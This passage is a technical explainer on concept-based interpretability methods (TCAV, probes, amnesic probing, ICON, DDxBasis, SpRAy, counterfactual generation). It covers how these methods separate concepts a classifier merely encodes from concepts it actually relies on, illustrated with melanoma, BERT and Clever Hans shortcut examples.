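The same concept can get different TCAV scores in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a vector in one layer can have the same effect as a vector in a later layer, for every input, only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector. The function is unlikely to have this form in a trained network.

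Probes for stripes in several layers of a ResNet-50 were all more than 96 percent accurate. Near the end of the network, TCAV indicated that stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards, but in earlier layers it indicated no effect. Such conflicts can be measured by scoring the agreement between layers from 0, where the layers split evenly on the direction of the effect, to 1, where they all agree. The average score was 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in this network, but 14 percent of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

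Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 melanoma classifier on ISIC2019 and made CAVs from 70 images per concept. Rulers seemed to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in a later layer. The two probes' accuracies differed by less than 1 percentage point, too little to choose between them.

The choice of negative examples also affects the concept vectors. For medical concepts such as irregular blood vessels, probes trained against random images were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. But the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels, which are opposite concepts, became more similar to each other than to almost any other concept, probably because both were trained against the same negative images and so partly represented the difference from those images. Nicolson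 and colleagues conclude that neither set of vectors gives meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. When all the example images had stripes on the left, the resulting vector represented "stripes on the left". Randomly flipping the example images reduces this problem, and it made the probes for rulers and dark borders more accurate.

Even with well-chosen images, a concept direction varies by chance from one sample to another. Schnoor and colleagues show that the covariance matrix of the pattern is

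Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the activations in the two sets and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. Suppose that the true product of gradient and pattern is 0.2, and that the activations in both sets have a standard deviation of 1 when multiplied by the gradient. With 50 images in each set, the standard error of the product is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so its sign will be wrong about 16 percent of the time. With 800 images in each set, the error falls to 0.05 and the sign is almost always right.

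Schnoor and colleagues also demonstrate an attack that manipulates a CAV to raise or lower the sensitivities of chosen classes. They describe it as a worst case. The attack works directly on a layer's activations, so an ordinary choice of negative images may not have such a large effect.

### When a non-zero product is evidence of reliance

The product of the gradient and a concept direction is evidence that the classifier relies on the concept only if the direction matches what happens when only the concept changes. Patterns don't meet this condition when the example images also differ in another way.

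The melanoma classifier's score is again 2·h₁ − 1, where h₁ is the raggedness of the edge and h₂ is the amount of ruler. Suppose h₁ averages 0.8 and h₂ is 1 in the example images with a ruler, while h₁ averages 0.3 and h₂ is 0 in those without one. The pattern for "ruler" is then (0.5, 1). Its dot product with the gradient (2, 0) is 1, although the classifier ignores rulers. With a linear final layer, this product always equals the difference between the two sets' average scores, here 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1, so it includes the effect of every difference between the sets that changes the score.

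A filter does better in this case. Since h₂ alone identifies the ruler perfectly, an unregularised probe can use the weights (0, 1), whose dot product with the gradient is zero. If h₂ were noisy, the probe would also put weight on h₁, because ragged edges help to predict rulers in these images. A filter can correct for a correlated concept that the layer represents separately, but suppressors can also distort it. Neither kind of direction is reliable for every dataset, and the problem grows when an audit covers many correlated concepts.

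The significance test in TCAV does not solve this problem, because random sets of images don't share the correlation. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which the only red shapes were triangles. The concept "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class's definition. The network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red. Perfect accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a network can give some weight to red without making any mistakes. Changing only the colour of each triangle would have been a more direct test. In another version of the dataset, red and triangles always appeared together. The CAVs for the two concepts were then almost identical, so no dot product with them could have separated the concepts.

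The best remedy is to use pairs of images that differ only in the concept, as Pahde and colleagues did to measure the true directions. If someone adds a ruler to a photograph without changing the mole, the raggedness stays the same and the difference in activations is (0, 1). Averaging these differences over many pairs gives a direction that other properties of the images cannot distort. The edits must leave no other traces, since a network could respond to the edge of a pasted object instead of the object.

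If v is the average change in activations when a ruler appears, and g is the gradient of the melanoma score minus the benign score, then g·v estimates how much a ruler raises the melanoma score relative to the benign score. This can show whether adding a ruler would change a prediction. If benign leads by 0.6 and g·v is 0.9, the linear estimate of the directional margin is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67 of the change that a ruler causes, so adding a ruler should change the prediction. If g·v is only 0.2, changing the prediction would take three times the change that a ruler causes, so the classifier's score responds to rulers but a single ruler would not alter this prediction.

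The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activations move, which may not hold in a ReLU network, so a zero product doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the concept. An investigator can take the gradient at a nearby boundary point, as boundary-based attribution methods do, or move the activations by the full amount and check the prediction. Doumanoglou and colleagues tried the second approach on a photograph that ResNet-18 had classified as a driveway with 69 percent confidence. When they replaced the encoding of the road with that of a building, the network predicted an apartment building with 22 percent confidence. When they instead replaced the building with an aeroplane, it predicted a runway with 57 percent confidence. Both changes crossed the decision boundary, which is stronger evidence of reliance than the sign of a gradient, although the altered activations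 may not correspond to any real photograph.

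## Telling concepts that drive predictions from concepts merely encoded

Pairs of images that differ only in one concept show how a layer's activations change when the concept appears. Whether that change affects the prediction depends on the layers that follow. At the final linear layer, investigators can calculate the effect exactly from the weights. Earlier in the network, they have to rely on less direct evidence from probes, removal experiments and statistics on what a layer contains.

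### An exact test at the final layer

The final layer turns the representation h into class scores f_k(h) = w_k·h + b_k. If h moves by v, the lead of class k over class l changes by

(w_k − w_l)·v.

If v is perpendicular to every difference between two class weight vectors, it doesn't change the gap between any two class scores, so the prediction stays the same however large v is. With K classes, it is enough to check the K − 1 differences from the first class, because the others are combinations of these.

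The differences therefore span at most K − 1 dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 final activations and ten classes, so at least 503 dimensions of its final representation have no effect on its predictions, although a probe can use all 512 to detect concepts.

The test must use the differences between the classes' weight vectors rather than the vectors themselves. Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Raising the third activation by 5 raises all three scores by 5 and changes no prediction, although TCAV would count the increase in favour of every class.

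Averaging over images can also hide a concept's effect. If a ruler raises the melanoma lead by 1 in half the images and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average movement is perpendicular to the weight difference, even though the ruler changes the lead in every image. Investigators should therefore test each pair of images separately.

### Why earlier layers are harder

The layers between an earlier representation and the scores are nonlinear, so the direction that changes a class's lead fastest varies from point to point. Moving in a direction perpendicular to the gradient at one point can still cross the boundary, as in the two-input network where DeepFool went wrong.

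Checking the next layer's weights can rule out some directions with certainty. If that layer multiplies 512 activations by a matrix that produces only 128 values, at least 384 dimensions have no effect on those values. Changes along those dimensions therefore can't affect the prediction, unless the network has residual connections that carry activations past the layer. A direction that does affect the 128 values may still be irrelevant to the prediction, because later layers can discard its effect.

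Later layers can also overwrite information. Huang and Chang's counting network computes its answer from a separate vector called the class token. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the token there with the one from another image did not change the prediction. Replacing it in the final layers did. They suggest that the middle layers were still adding information from the image patches to the token.

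### Stretching features across the boundary and along it

*Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares changes along the normal to the boundary with changes along the boundary. It measures how densely examples crowd around the boundary by taking the share of examples within a small distance t of it, then dividing by t and by the share of examples in the smaller predicted class.

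Now let a smooth map T transform the representation. They prove that the contribution of each piece of boundary changes by the factor

||(DT)^(−⊤) n||,

where n is the unit normal and DT is the matrix of T's derivatives. Stretching by a factor s along the normal gives 1/s, so doubling all distances across the boundary halves the crowding. Stretching along the boundary gives 1, because the examples thin out exactly as much as the boundary grows. Across 74 artificial transformations, the measured values differed from the predicted ones by a median of 0.38 percent.

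They then took CIFAR-100 features from two trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each of eight pairs of classes. They stretched the features along one direction, trained new classifiers, and counted how many labelled examples per class these needed to reach 90 percent of the best accuracy. Doubling distances along the normal to the decision boundary reduced that number from 3.62 to 2.08, while doubling them along a direction within the boundary changed it by only 0.02.

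Features that vary widely along a boundary can therefore be easy for a probe to read without making the classes much easier to separate. The experiment doesn't show which concepts an existing classifier uses, because Zhang and colleagues trained new classifiers after each stretch. They had also used all the labels to find the normal, so stretching along it gave the new classifiers a lot of information about the labels.

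### What probe accuracy leaves open

A probe may succeed through its own learning ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can exploit noise even if the representation doesn't contain the concept. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels, with one fixed label for each word. The real probe's advantage over the control probe is better evidence than its accuracy alone that the layer encodes the concept, but it doesn't show that later layers use it.

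In language models, the features that encode a concept can differ greatly from those that affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* used a sparse autoencoder to split a true/false probe into features. It ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Switching off features in both rankings changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features only in the probe ranking and 1 percent for random ones.

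*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode which broader category a word belongs to. Probing worked reasonably well on one of them, Qwen3 14B, but moving its activations along the directions found only weakly affected the words it predicted.

Gradients provide some evidence that a model uses a concept in earlier layers. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) calculate the gradient of a language model's loss with respect to a layer's activations and measure what share of its squared length lies in the directions a probe uses. In a layer with 1,000 activations, one random direction captures 0.1 percent on average. If the probe's direction captures 0.8 percent, eight times as much, it scores 3 on their base-2 logarithmic scale. They then subtract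 the score of a control probe to get what they call Concept Energy.

They followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two Pythia language models. Probe performance usually rose steadily, while Concept Energy often peaked and fell, sometimes more than once. Concept Energy's first clear peak came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Probe performance is therefore a poor guide to when the loss depends most on a concept's direction. But Concept Energy relies on the probe's direction, which suppressors can distort, and on gradients, which describe only small changes.

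### Removing a concept from the representation

A more direct test is to remove the concept and see whether the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the subspace perpendicular to the probe's weights, so that this probe no longer works.
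3. Train a new probe on the result. Stop when it does little better than always guessing the most common value.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT originally predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. This figure is high because the input included the word BERT had to predict. The last four columns of the table are percentages.

| Property | Dimensions removed | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common guess | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
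|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT used them. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence there is weak because they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal did almost as much damage.

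The result also depends on the task. When the word BERT had to predict was masked, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly in that setting.

### How removal can create reliance

Removing a concept can damage other features that correlate with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a maximum-margin probe may use such features even if the concept's own features identify it perfectly. If the correlated features also predict the concept for the examples closest to the probe's boundary, giving these features some weight widens the margin.

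Suppose h₁ represents the raggedness of a mole's edge and h₂ the presence of a ruler, both centred on zero. A classifier predicts melanoma when h₁ is positive and ignores h₂. Because ragged moles often appear with rulers, the ruler probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting the activations then replaces h₁ with

0.64h₁ − 0.48h₂.

A mole with h₁ = 0.5 should be on the melanoma side. After the projection, its value is 0.80 without a ruler (h₂ = −1) but −0.16 with one (h₂ = 1). The projection was meant to remove information about rulers, but it has made the predictions depend on them. An investigator who sees the predictions change could wrongly conclude that the original classifier relied on rulers. A second projection would erase everything left in this two-dimensional representation.

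In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that removing a concept destroyed more of the task's features the more strongly they correlated with the concept, until the classifier guessed at random. Training a network against a probe, another common way to remove a concept, also left some of the concept's features in place.

Removing random directions doesn't control for this problem, because they lack the correlation. In a second, more informative control, Elazar and colleagues supplied the true value of the removed property and retrained BERT's output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3 percent for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information. Full recovery doesn't rule out such damage, since the retrained layer may compensate for it.

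### Useful features that a classifier neglects

A classifier can also encode the right feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed this in 2022 by taking networks that had learned shortcuts and retraining only the last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. On Waterbirds and similar datasets, accuracy on the worst group rose sharply and roughly matched that of methods that train the whole network with knowledge of the groups.

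For example, let h₁ be +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and let h₂ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A classifier with the score 0.2h₁ + h₂ gives a landbird on water a score of 0.8 and classifies it as a waterbird. Retraining on data with independent backgrounds could change the score to h₁, which classifies this bird correctly. The representation stays the same, so it must already have contained the information about shape.

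A network can therefore have low accuracy on unusual combinations even if it has learned the right features. But the retrained layer, like a probe, shows only which features are available in the representation. Finding out how much the original classifier used those features requires examining its original weights.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Most probes and concept activation vectors consider one concept at a time. ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues introduced in 2026, analyses all the labelled concepts together. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains:

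1. Record the layer's activations for every image in the auditing dataset. Put the concepts and the correct labels in a second table, and scale every column in both tables to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Use partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that have the highest possible covariance.
3. Subtract from each table what its own weighted sum accounts for, then look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance between the tables.
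4. For each pair, calculate how much of the layer's variance the activation sum accounts for. Use regression to find how much of this the concepts explain.
5. Divide the explained part among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest squared weight in the pair. Each concept receives only the variance that the earlier ones have not explained.
6. Add up each concept's shares over all the pairs. The remainder is the unexplained share.

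Step 5 determines how variance that several concepts could explain is divided among them. Suppose a sum of activations has a correlation of 0.9 with sex and 0.8 with income, and the correlation between sex and income is also 0.8. Sex and income together explain 83 percent of the sum's variance. If sex comes first, it receives 81 percent and income 2 percent, but if income comes first, it receives 64 percent and sex 19 percent.

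ICON puts sex first because it has the larger weight. This rule reduces false alarms when one concept merely accompanies another, but it is a convention, since the data alone cannot determine how to divide shared variance. If the two weights are nearly equal, a slightly different sample could reverse the order and move most of the credit from one concept to the other.

### Following a concept from the early layers to the score

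Because the shares, including the unexplained one, add up to 1 in every layer, an investigator can compare a concept's share across layers. Rane and colleagues compared two skin-cancer networks on the same images, some with a microscope lens pasted in. The first network's training images never included the lens, while the second was trained with it in 40 percent of melanoma images. The early layers of both networks encoded the lens. It disappeared from the later layers of the first network but still had a substantial share in the second network's scores.

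They trained ten networks in all, with the lens in 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma training images, and examined them on the same auditing dataset. As that percentage increased, the lens's importance in the class scores rose from about 0 to 43 percent. In the clean network, its importance stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers, even when its correlation with melanoma in the auditing dataset reached 0.94. The importance of a timestamp absent from the training images also stayed below 1 percent, whereas one type of concept activation vector put it between 0.5 and 11 percent.

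The 43 percent is the lens's share of only the variance that the listed concepts and classes explain. In both the clean network and the one trained with the lens in 40 percent of melanomas, the concepts and classes left about 80 percent or more of the variance in every hidden layer unexplained. Even in the class scores, they left 55 and 42 percent unexplained. The unexplained variance may come from concepts missing from the list or from concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly, and ICON cannot distinguish the two.

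The test also did not cover a strong correlation between the lens and melanoma. Rane and colleagues measured the rise to 43 percent on images where that correlation was only 0.30. If the two nearly always appeared together, much of the effect of a shortcut that the network really used could be wrongly attributed to the melanoma label.

### How accurate are the shares?

To test ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated artificial images and trained 90 small networks on them. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. To measure each concept's true importance, they varied it in the image generator and recorded how much of a layer's variance this caused.

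Every method received 30 concepts and 500 images. The seven baselines were linear probes, two types of concept activation vector and four regression measures. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest baseline error | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the score | 0.34 | 0.52 | Variance each concept explains alone |
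| One layer before the score | 0.22 | 0.39 | Variance lost when a concept is left out |
| Score | 0.15 | 0.14 | Variance lost when a concept is left out |

ICON's main advantage was in handling correlated concepts. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's importance score grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with a linear probe, but by at most 1.2 with ICON. The comparison is slightly unfair to probes and concept activation vectors because their scores are not shares of variance.

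The "true importance" in this test measures what a layer encodes rather than what the classifier relies on. Two layers before the score, 13 concepts that were visible in the images but had no bearing on the label accounted for 72 to 84 percent of the true importance. At the score, they accounted for only 1 to 2 percent. Even an accurate estimate of a concept's share in an earlier layer therefore doesn't show that the concept affects the prediction. The share at the score is better evidence of reliance, and an ordinary regression estimated it as well as ICON did.

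### Checks on brain scans

Rane and colleagues also used ICON on two networks whose true concepts were unknown. The first used brain scans to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing so, with 60.0 percent accuracy. Sex had the largest share of the ICON score, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more. When they trained a new network on data with no correlation between sex and binge drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, close to chance. Most of the first network's success therefore seems to have depended on that correlation.

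The second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77 percent of the variance in its output to age and left 22 percent unexplained. A linear probe also ranked employment status, sex and several other concepts highly.

To settle the disagreement, Rane and colleagues ran two checks on the top five concepts from each method. In the first, they selected people so that the concept no longer correlated with age, and measured how much the network's error changed. In the second, they regressed both the network's output and the concept on age and the other concepts, then tested whether the residuals were still correlated.

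| Concept | ICON's share, % | Probe score | Change in error, years | Dependence found in second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4 | 0.001 | could not test | yes |
| Reaction time | 0.1 | 0.082 | +0.010 | yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1 | 0.007 | −0.031 | yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.1 | 0.000 | −0.069 | no |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1 | 0.072 | +0.038 | no |
| Household income | 0.0 | 0.072 | +0.024 | no |
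| Sex | 0.0 | 0.108 | −0.002 | no |
| Employment status | 0.0 | 0.360 | could not test | no |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The second check found a dependence for exactly the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, though blood pressure nearly became a fourth, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a threshold of 0.00625. Neither check supports the probe's high scores for sex and employment status.

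### Explained variance is not an intervention

ICON measures associations, so it can credit a concept that the classifier doesn't use. If the list of concepts omits ragged mole edges, a ruler that often appears beside ragged moles can explain part of the score. Adding the correct label to the list helps only if the label explains the score better than the ruler does.

A concept's share of the variance can also understate its influence when the concept is rare. Suppose a timestamp appears in 1 percent of images and raises the score by 4, while everything else gives the score a standard deviation of 2. The timestamp's variance is 0.01 · 0.99 · 4², or about 0.16, compared with 4 from everything else. Its share is about 4 percent, although it could reverse many of the predictions for images that contain it. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests.

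### Splitting a single decision exactly

ICON describes averages over a dataset. To explain a single prediction, one can instead build a classifier whose scores are sums of separate contributions. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, do this for medical images. They take a general image network, leave its weights unchanged and train 144 detectors on its layers. Each detector u produces a value g_u between 0 and 1 and has a non-negative weight W_uk for every class k. The class score is

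f_k = Σ g_u W_uk + b_k.

They then group the detectors into four to six axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. An axis's contribution to the lead of class k over class l is the sum of g_u(W_uk − W_ul) over its detectors. If a detector belongs to several axes, its contribution is split among them. The axes' contributions plus the difference in constants, b_k − b_l, add up exactly to the lead.

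Suppose three detectors have the values 0.8, 0.5 and 1. Their weights are 3, 1 and 0 for melanoma and 0, 2 and 1 for a harmless mole. The scores are 2.9 and 2.0, so the classifier predicts melanoma by a margin of 0.9. If the first detector forms one axis and the other two form a second, the axes contribute +2.4 and −1.5 to this margin. Without the first axis, the classifier would predict a harmless mole.

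This decomposition is exact for any grouping, because regrouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the total. Exactness therefore doesn't show that an axis represents a single concept. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and name the axes afterwards using image–language models and dataset labels.

To test whether an axis can isolate a shortcut, they drew a green dot on 90 percent of the melanoma training images and 5 percent of the others. On test images with the dot moved to other classes, accuracy was 25.1 percentage points lower. The dot's effect was spread over 12 detectors, but one end of one axis held 83 percent of the dot's evidence for melanoma. Removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1 to 78.0 percent, while removing the best other axis lowered it by 1.2 points on average. Removing an axis intervenes on the classifier itself, so the result is stronger evidence of reliance than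 a share of variance.

For chest X-rays, one axis tracked whether the beam entered the patient from the back or the front. The front-entry view is common for very ill patients, whom staff X-ray in bed. Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC (the probability that a random image with a finding scores higher than a random image without it) of 0.88 for images that fit the usual link between view and finding, and 0.66 for images that did not. The two groups of patients may also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than removing an axis.

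ICON can audit an existing network but needs labelled concepts. DDxBasis finds its own concepts, but its exact explanation applies only to the new classifier built on top of the image network.

### Testing whether an explanation reproduces the scores

Many other methods find concept directions in an existing network and assign each an importance. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether these explanations match what the final layer computes. For each class, they multiply the amount of each concept by its stated importance, add the results and compare the total with the network's score. They measure the average error in the scores and half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1.

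They first checked the test itself. An explanation made from the final layer's own weights had no error. Replacing the importances with random numbers raised the probability error to 0.862, and randomizing the directions as well raised it to 0.883. Two earlier tests failed this check because they ignored the stated importances. One of them also rebuilt the representation with a trained network, which made a random explanation look better than a perfect one.

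Kumar and Ahuja then examined seven methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE reproduced the predicted class for 98.9 percent of images, but its probability error was 0.628. An explanation can therefore match the predicted class while misrepresenting how close the other classes are, and so how far the image is from the decision boundary.

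Adding 3 to every score could increase the average error in the scores by as much as 3 without changing the differences between scores or any prediction. Comparing those differences would be better for questions about the boundary.

Kumar and Ahuja avoid the common alternative of deleting a concept and checking how the prediction changes. Setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, may disturb other concepts and can produce activations that no real image would cause. But their test applies only to the final layer. At an earlier layer, even the right concepts and importances might not add up to the correct scores, because the layers between it and the output are nonlinear.

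## Detecting Clever Hans strategies by crossing the boundary

A classifier can do well on a test set by using a shortcut that the test images share with the training images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a deep network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately, but the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on a source tag, a line of text near the edge of about a fifth of the horse photographs.

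When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier favored "horse" much less strongly, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This edit moved the image across the decision boundary by changing a single concept, so it is direct evidence that the classifier relies on the tag. However, the researchers knew to edit the tag only because another method had pointed them to it.

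### Clustering heatmaps

That method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produces a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to a class score. It starts with the score and works backwards through the classifier. If z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, unit i receives the relevance

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j.

For example, if a unit with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, the two units that sent them get relevances of 2 and 1. The total relevance in every layer equals the class score.

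Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, and usually shrink it.
2. Link each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, which gives a graph.
3. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. Large gaps between the smallest eigenvalues suggest that the heatmaps form distinct groups.
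4. Cluster the heatmaps using the eigenvectors. A person then looks at each cluster and decides whether it shows a valid strategy.

For the horse photographs, SpRAy produced four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained source tags, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the borders to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

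SpRAy doesn't examine the decision boundary. Suppose the score for "horse" is 4, of which the tag contributes 3 and the horse 1. Deleting the tag changes the prediction if the score for "car" is 2 but not if it is 0.5, yet the heatmap for "horse" is the same in both cases.

The method also needs enough images of each kind to form clusters. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to find the images that break a shortcut, but it struggled when such images were very rare or when the features were complex.

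### Crossing the boundary with a generative model

Instead of asking which pixels contributed to a prediction, investigators can ask what would have to change for the classifier to give a different one. A search in pixel space usually ends in an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original. To get a visible change, researchers search with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images:

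1. Encode the image in the form that the generative model uses internally.
2. Change this code in the direction that raises the score of another class.
3. Turn the new code back into an image and classify it.
4. Repeat until the image is just past the boundary.
5. Compare the final image with the original and record which concepts changed.

The result is a counterfactual example. Delzer and Bender call it true if the proper feature changed, and false if the prediction changed but the correct label did not. They illustrate this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photos, to which they added a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. In a true counterfactual for "smiling", the mouth changes, while in a false one the face stays serious and the watermark becomes bolder.

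A small example shows why the search exposes the shortcut. Let m be the amount of smile and t the boldness of the watermark, both between −1 and 1, and suppose the network predicts "smiling" when 0.2m + t is positive. A serious face with a faint watermark (m = t = −1) has a score of −1.2. Even the broadest smile would raise the score only to −0.8, so changing the mouth alone cannot reach the boundary. Making the watermark bolder reaches the boundary at t = 0.2, with the face still serious.

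A good counterfactual makes a small but visible change, keeps the image realistic, and ideally changes only one concept, but these requirements conflict. Delzer and Bender use the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which searches with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images step by step. SCE first trains a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients, because even realistic images can cross the boundary through tiny local errors. After finding one counterfactual, it blocks the directions already used, so the next must change something else. Such generators usually need training on each new dataset, but *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) avoids this by using large pretrained image generators.

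Researchers can also decode a very small step instead of a complete crossing. Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, attach a classifier and an image decoder to the same two-dimensional representation. They find the direction in which the classifier's probabilities are most sensitive, then calculate how the decoded features change along it. With two classes, the matrix that measures this sensitivity is

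p(1 − p) · g gᵀ,

where p is the probability of one class and g is the gradient of the score difference. The most sensitive direction is therefore g, which on the boundary is the normal vector. They demonstrate the idea on artificial 1s and 7s that vary only in the length of the top line and the angle of the vertical one, before applying it to particle physics.

### Measuring what changes between dog breeds

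Comparing images by eye is slow and subjective, so Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, measured the changes automatically. They generated 5,000 images per class with StyleGAN-XL, a generator that covers all the ImageNet classes, and ran them through a ResNet-50. They then used linear regression to map the 2,048 activations in the network's last hidden layer to the generator's code, which let them generate an image for any set of activations.

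To cross the boundary, they changed the activations to raise the target class's score and lower the original class's, with a penalty for moving far from the original code. They stopped when the network assigned the newly drawn image, not just the altered activations, to the target class.

A second network, trained on five hand-labelled images per class, outlined nine parts of the dog, such as the ears, legs and snout. The researchers measured the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each part, giving 45 measurements per image. Along the path from a pug to a Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily, while brightness levelled off after the boundary. Along the path from a border collie to a Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary. The images immediately before and after the boundary looked the same even though the predicted probability changed abruptly,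 so the measurements are informative only over a longer stretch of the path.

These changes don't prove that the network relies on ear size or brightness. Regression can change a concept in the image that the network doesn't encode, as long as that concept correlates with one the network does encode. Suppose a layer represents only the raggedness of a mole, and in the generated images raggedness has a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of ruler in view. If both have a standard deviation of 1, raising the raggedness by 1 raises the best linear prediction of the ruler by 0.8, so 0.8 units of ruler are added to the picture. The new image may cross the boundary, but only because the mole is more ragged.

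Wehrheim and colleagues did not test a network with a known shortcut, so they had no correct answer to check their measurements against. They also used only generated images, and their method did not work for vision transformers.

### Correcting classifiers with generated counterexamples

False counterfactuals can help repair a classifier as well as diagnose it. In the watermark example, the search produces serious faces with bold watermarks, which the training data lack. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) show each counterfactual to a "teacher", who judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, they add the image to the training data with its original label. They then retrain the classifier and repeat the process. They call the method Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD).

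They tested it on five datasets. For the first four in the table, they used 1,000 images and set the correlation between label and shortcut to 0.96. If this is an ordinary correlation between two evenly split properties, about 20 of the 1,000 images break the pattern. The last three columns give the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut. A classifier that used only the shortcut would average 50 percent.

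| Dataset | Proper feature | Shortcut | Before | After CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| CelebA, smiling | Facial expression | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| CelebA, blond | Hair colour | Gender | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer cells in tissue | Hospital's scanner and staining | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
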